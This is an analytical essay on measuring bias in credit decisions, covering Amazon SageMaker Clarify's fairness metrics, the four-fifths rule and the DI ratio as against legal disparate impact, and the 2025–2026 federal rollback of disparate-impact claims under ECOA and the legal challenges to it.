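The imaginary lender would fail six of the seven comparisons. A gap in most of these measures therefore can't distinguish a lender that discriminates from one that applies a single risk standard to groups with different risks. Real lenders failed the one test the imaginary lender would pass and roughly passed one of the six it would fail. To explain this, Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lenders' risk models may underestimate Black applicants' risk of default, that lenders may be trying to approve more minority borrowers, or that they may consider a loan's profit as well as its risk.

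Conditional statistical parity, the definition most similar to CDD, gave very different results depending on what the researchers held constant. The estimated gap in denials shrank as they added controls such as income, credit score and the loan's size relative to the property's value. The largest estimate was more than six times the smallest. Adding the county shrank the gap further, but controlling for location can hide redlining, the problem Jung and colleagues described. Some gap remained in the mortgage market under every version of the measure, whereas the invented lender's gap disappeared once loan type was taken into account.

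Splitting the data by state also makes some samples small again. For equality of opportunity, the researchers kept states with as few as five Black applicants who had sent multiple applications and repaid. No state ranked among the ten best or the ten worst on all the measures they compared, so the state a regulator identified as least fair would depend on the measure. The study covers only approvals and denials, not interest rates or people whom lenders discouraged from applying.

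### Clarify in use

Amazon's engineers considered offering fewer metrics in Clarify to avoid overwhelming users, but kept a wide range because customers in different industries needed different ones. They selected a small set by default. Hardt and colleagues reported that, for a million records, computing the pre-training metrics took one minute and cost $0.03, while the post-training metrics took 14 minutes and cost $0.13. SHAP took over 13 hours for 100,000 records on a single machine, before the engineers spread the work across several.

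In the first few months after launch, 36% of Clarify jobs measured bias and 64% measured feature importance. These shares don't show that customers cared less about bias, because they count jobs rather than customers, and one customer with an hourly monitoring schedule generates many jobs. AutoPilot, another Amazon product, which builds models automatically, also accounted for 54% of the feature-importance jobs. If that figure covers the same months, and AutoPilot ran no bias jobs, then bias made up about 55% of the remaining jobs.

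Both customer stories in the paper are about explaining a model's predictions. Zopa, a British lender, used SHAP to show its underwriters why a model had flagged an application as possible fraud. The German football league used SHAP to explain a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a shot. Neither story involves a bias metric, so the paper gives no example of a lender that used Clarify to find a gap between groups and then changed its model because of it.

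The engineers' main usability lesson was that they couldn't count on people to read the documentation. Early users had to write a configuration file by hand and often named the wrong fields or labels, so the team replaced it with menus. Customers also asked which bias metric mattered for them, a question that menus couldn't resolve. Hardt and colleagues advise product, policy, legal and engineering teams to reach agreement with users and affected communities. They don't explain what to do when these groups disagree, which seems likely when one metric favours the lender's current model and another doesn't.

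AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, and AWS maintains its security and availability but plans no new features. The main documentation page, *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify*, now carries a notice of the closure. AWS gives no reason beyond "careful consideration", so the decision is not evidence that the measures failed or that lenders stopped wanting them.

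AWS describes the bias metrics in *Clarify availability change* as "standardized arithmetic, not a library dependency" and tells users to compute them with general-purpose Python tools. For feature importance, it recommends the open-source SHAP library, which Clarify uses. AWS is right about the arithmetic, since a lender that applies the same formulas to the same counts will get the same results as before.

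The measures are easy to calculate, but standard formulas don't settle which ones to use. New customers also can't use the menus that Amazon built after seeing how often people made mistakes. When Amazon adopted CDD, Brent Mittelstadt, who helped invent it, told Amazon Science that a tool like Clarify had to reach the people who develop AI systems. Developers can still use CDD, but new customers have to program it themselves.

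AWS refers readers to its reference pages for the exact formulas, but those pages give contradictory interpretations of the difference in conditional acceptance and omit group d from the subgroup formula for CDD. A lender that writes its own version should first test it on a small table whose answers it can work out by hand.

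## Disparate impact as a number and as a legal claim, 2021–2026

Amazon named its DI ratio after the legal claim of disparate impact. Anyone can calculate the ratio from the number of people in each group who applied and the number the model approved. But the legal claim is an argument in court about what caused a gap between groups, whether the lender had a good reason for it and whether the lender could have avoided it.

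Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, describe the claim in three steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a specific policy of the lender and shows that it harmed a protected group disproportionately.
2. The lender can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative.

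Until July 2026, the federal rules for lenders contained much the same test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in every kind of credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) summarises the old official commentary, under which a practice with a disparate impact could be illegal unless the lender had a sound business reason for it and no less harmful practice would reasonably serve that purpose "as well". The commentary's example was a minimum income for an overdraft. More women than men might fall below the minimum, but the lender could probably keep it if income predicted repayment.

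A DI ratio can help with only the first step, and it isn't enough even for that. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a claim based on a statistical disparity fails if the plaintiff can't point to the policy that caused the disparity.

### Where the 0.80 line comes from

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978 to cover hiring tests and similar practices. If one group's selection rate was less than four fifths of the highest group's, the agencies would generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap could still count if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on only a few people.

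Lending has no such rule. Kumar and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has never explained how to measure a disparity under ECOA, and that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants rather than all applicants. Federal agencies preferred statistics that control for creditworthiness, such as group d's extra chance of refusal when other credit factors are held constant.

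A lender whose approval ratio is above 0.80 can still face a disparate impact claim. Suppose a lender approves 98% of group a and 90% of group d. The ratio is 0.92, but the lender refuses people in group d five times as often as people in group a. If an unnecessary requirement caused those refusals, a claim could succeed.

### What a ratio of 0.60 would mean in court

The invented lender's model has a ratio of 0.60. With 1,000 applicants, a ratio this low is very unlikely to be due to chance, unlike in the German credit example. But the ratio changes considerably depending on which applicants are compared.

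| Applicants compared | Group a approved | Group d approved | DI ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 600 of 800 | 90 of 200 | 0.60 |
| People the loan officers had approved | 520 of 560 | 75 of 100 | 0.81 |
| Type 1 loans | 510 of 600 | 40 of 50 | 0.94 |
| Type 2 loans | 90 of 200 | 50 of 150 | 0.74 |

The lender's lawyers would point to the second row, since courts want to compare qualified applicants. The plaintiff would reply that an officer's approval is a poor test of who was qualified if the officers were biased. The plaintiff would also have to find out what in the model produces the gap for type 2 loans, which is difficult without access to it.

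Lenders usually justify a model by showing that it predicts repayment. This one predicts what loan officers would have decided, which is harder to defend as a business need. Kumar and colleagues cite Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's point that a lender has to defend its choice of what to predict. Still, as of 2022, nobody had successfully challenged credit scores on disparate impact grounds, partly because regulators took a generous view of business necessity and partly because lenders could credibly argue that scoring gave minority applicants more credit than other methods did.

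The two sides might then dispute whether the lender had a less discriminatory alternative. The current model's decisions match the officers' for 840 of the 1,000 applicants. Suppose the plaintiff's expert builds another model that matches 838 and approves 590 people from group a and 110 from group d. Its ratio is 0.75, and 20 more people in group d get loans. A court would have to decide whether a model that makes two more errors per thousand applicants serves the lender's need "as well". Machine learning makes this question more pressing because software can test hundreds of models and will often find several with nearly the same accuracy but different gaps between the groups.

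### Criticism of the ratio, and a defence

Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen stated the main criticism in the title of a 2022 paper, *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*. They argued that computer scientists had mistaken one part of the law for the whole and built the mistake into fairness software. A product manager who sees "Disparate Impact: 0.85" on a report could easily conclude that there is no legal problem.

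Kumar and colleagues agree that no fairness metric can exactly capture whether a decision is illegal. Of the measures they review, they consider equality of opportunity a close match for the ECOA precedents because it compares qualified applicants. This measure corresponds to Clarify's recall difference.

They also think that metrics can be useful as evidence in court, in internal audits and as targets when building a model. The same defence is reasonable for the DI ratio, provided the lender treats it as a screen. The ratio can be calculated from four counts, without repayment data. A false alarm takes some staff time to investigate, whereas a gap that nobody looks for may last for years. But false alarms will be frequent, since even the imaginary race-blind lender in the mortgage study could trigger one. A lender that investigates only ratios below 0.80 will also miss cases like the one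 with five times as many refusals.

### Data that lenders may not collect

Most US lenders can't calculate the ratio directly for race or sex, because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask applicants about either. Mortgages are the main exception, since the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect and report this information. Lenders may also ask for it to test their own compliance, as long as they tell applicants that answering is voluntary. Kumar and colleagues report that few lenders do so, possibly because they fear the data would help someone sue them.

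The usual workaround is to estimate race from surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the CFPB has used in enforcement cases. Its errors can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the method labels 200 of the invented lender's applicants as group d, but only 140 of them belong to it, and the group's other 60 members are among the 800 applicants not labelled d. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the lender would measure approval rates of 54% for group d and 73% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.74 instead of 0.60. If the errors depend on income or neighbourhood, the measured gap could instead be too large.

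When the CFPB rewrote Regulation B in 2026, some commenters asked it to confirm that lenders could keep using such estimates to check their compliance. It declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It didn't ban the practice, but cautious lenders may well want more assurance.

### Correcting a model without disparate treatment

A lender can break the law by how it closes a gap between groups. Regulation B's commentary allows credit-scoring systems to use age under certain conditions but no other protected characteristic. That rules out race or sex as a feature, and a lower cut-off for group d would raise the same problem. So would the "disparate impact remover" if it requires each applicant's group to adjust their data.

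Reweighing is a less clear case legally because it uses group membership only in training. The finished model never receives the applicant's group, but the lender has still changed the model because of its effect on groups. A lender that builds several models without group data and then picks the one with the smallest gap faces somewhat less legal risk, though it too has chosen a model because of its effect on groups.

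The leading case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), comes from employment law. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than minority candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair before anyone takes it. By analogy, a lender should look for alternatives before it uses a model on real applicants. It is uncertain how far courts would extend this reasoning to credit.

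### How federal agencies dropped the claim

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues described a general consensus that ECOA allowed disparate-impact claims, although the Supreme Court had never ruled on it. President Trump's executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That August, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank supervisor, removed all references to disparate impact from its examination manual, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025).

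In November 2025, the CFPB proposed changing Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026. The change took effect on 21 July, as the law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

The old regulation stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The bureau replaced that sentence with one that begins "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Under the new commentary, using a neutral criterion is illegal only if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody "designed or applied" it intending to help or harm people on that basis.

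This change matters for machine learning because a model can rely on proxies such as postcodes without anyone at the lender intending it. The lender might have had to justify using postcodes under the old commentary, but under the new one a plaintiff has to prove intent. Evidence that the lender knew about a low DI ratio and ignored it might help the plaintiff's case, but it would not by itself prove intent.

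The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, a practice that none of the metrics can detect. It barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes meant to meet social needs.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, issued on 7 August according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, announced that the agency would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims "in any context". The FTC will still bring disparate-treatment cases under ECOA.

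In 2024 the commission accused the car dealer Asbury Automotive of discriminating against Black and Latino customers. In 2025 the commissioners dropped the ECOA charge because they lacked evidence of disparate treatment and could have pursued it only on a disparate-impact theory.

### The argument over ECOA

The agencies argue mainly from ECOA's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, largely because the act forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase that refers to consequences. ECOA forbids lenders "to discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other characteristics, and the bureau finds no reference to consequences in that wording.

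Opponents reasonably reply that the Fair Housing Act's separate section on mortgage lending also lacks such a phrase, yet the Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the mortgage section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless disparate-impact claims existed, and that ECOA has no similar exemption. That difference is real, but the bureau concedes that the Court gave little explanation for its conclusion about the mortgage section, so it is hard to know how much the exemption mattered.

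The statute's history supports the opponents. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs*, the diploma case, as a guide. The bureau considers a committee report too weak to outweigh the text. Two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows the claim and two more have assumed it does, but the bureau gives these decisions little weight because, it says, none analysed the wording closely.

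The two sides also disagree about the practical effects of disparate-impact claims. The bureau and the FTC argue that these claims push lenders to balance outcomes by race, which may violate the Constitution. The FTC adds that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently", so enforcers can pick whichever disparity they dislike. It calls BISG "dodgy" and lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies".

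The business justification is meant to address the commission's point about ordinary policies, but the commission says it often provides little protection. The record up to 2022 suggests otherwise, at least for credit scores. But that record doesn't include the pressure on lenders to settle, and the commission's own cases against car dealers show that some disputed theories never reach a judge.

Opponents of the change told the bureau that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. The bureau replied that using proxies or pretexts to discriminate remains illegal. It added that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that might expand access to credit. The ban on pretexts does little about proxies used unintentionally, but the bureau says Congress chose not to cover those cases.

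Two lawsuits ask courts to overturn the new rule. The plaintiffs in the earlier one, in the federal court for the District of Columbia, want the court to vacate the rule, according to an article in the National Consumer Law Center's digital library. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as widening an ongoing legal battle.

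The Massachusetts plaintiffs challenge all three changes. In Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, their lawyers argue that Regulation B has reduced discrimination since the 1970s, but that discrimination persists, sometimes disguised in products that use AI. They also cite figures showing that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Such a gap is a good reason to investigate, although it doesn't identify the practice responsible. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the bureau's interpretation may not prevail.

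### What remains in force

No agency can repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so lenders' exposure to disparate-impact claims in December 2026 depends on the type of loan and the state.

| Law | Credit covered | Disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other housing loans | Still available under the 2015 Supreme Court decision, though federal agencies have stepped back |
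| ECOA | All credit, including cards and car loans | Rejected by the CFPB, the FTC and the Justice Department; the Supreme Court has not ruled |
| State laws | Varies | Still available in many states |

A legal commentary on Mondaq advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. The FTC acknowledges that its policy doesn't override state law. For a national lender, keeping one set of tests may be simpler than working out where it can safely stop testing.

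Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. By 3 September 2026, California's legislature had passed a bill, not yet law, that would let the state step up enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing, according to Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

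The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This objection clearly applies if the only remedy is a different cut-off for each group, but much less clearly if a lender can choose a different model that applies the same rule to everyone and never receives applicants' race. The case could therefore affect whether lenders may look for less discriminatory alternatives.
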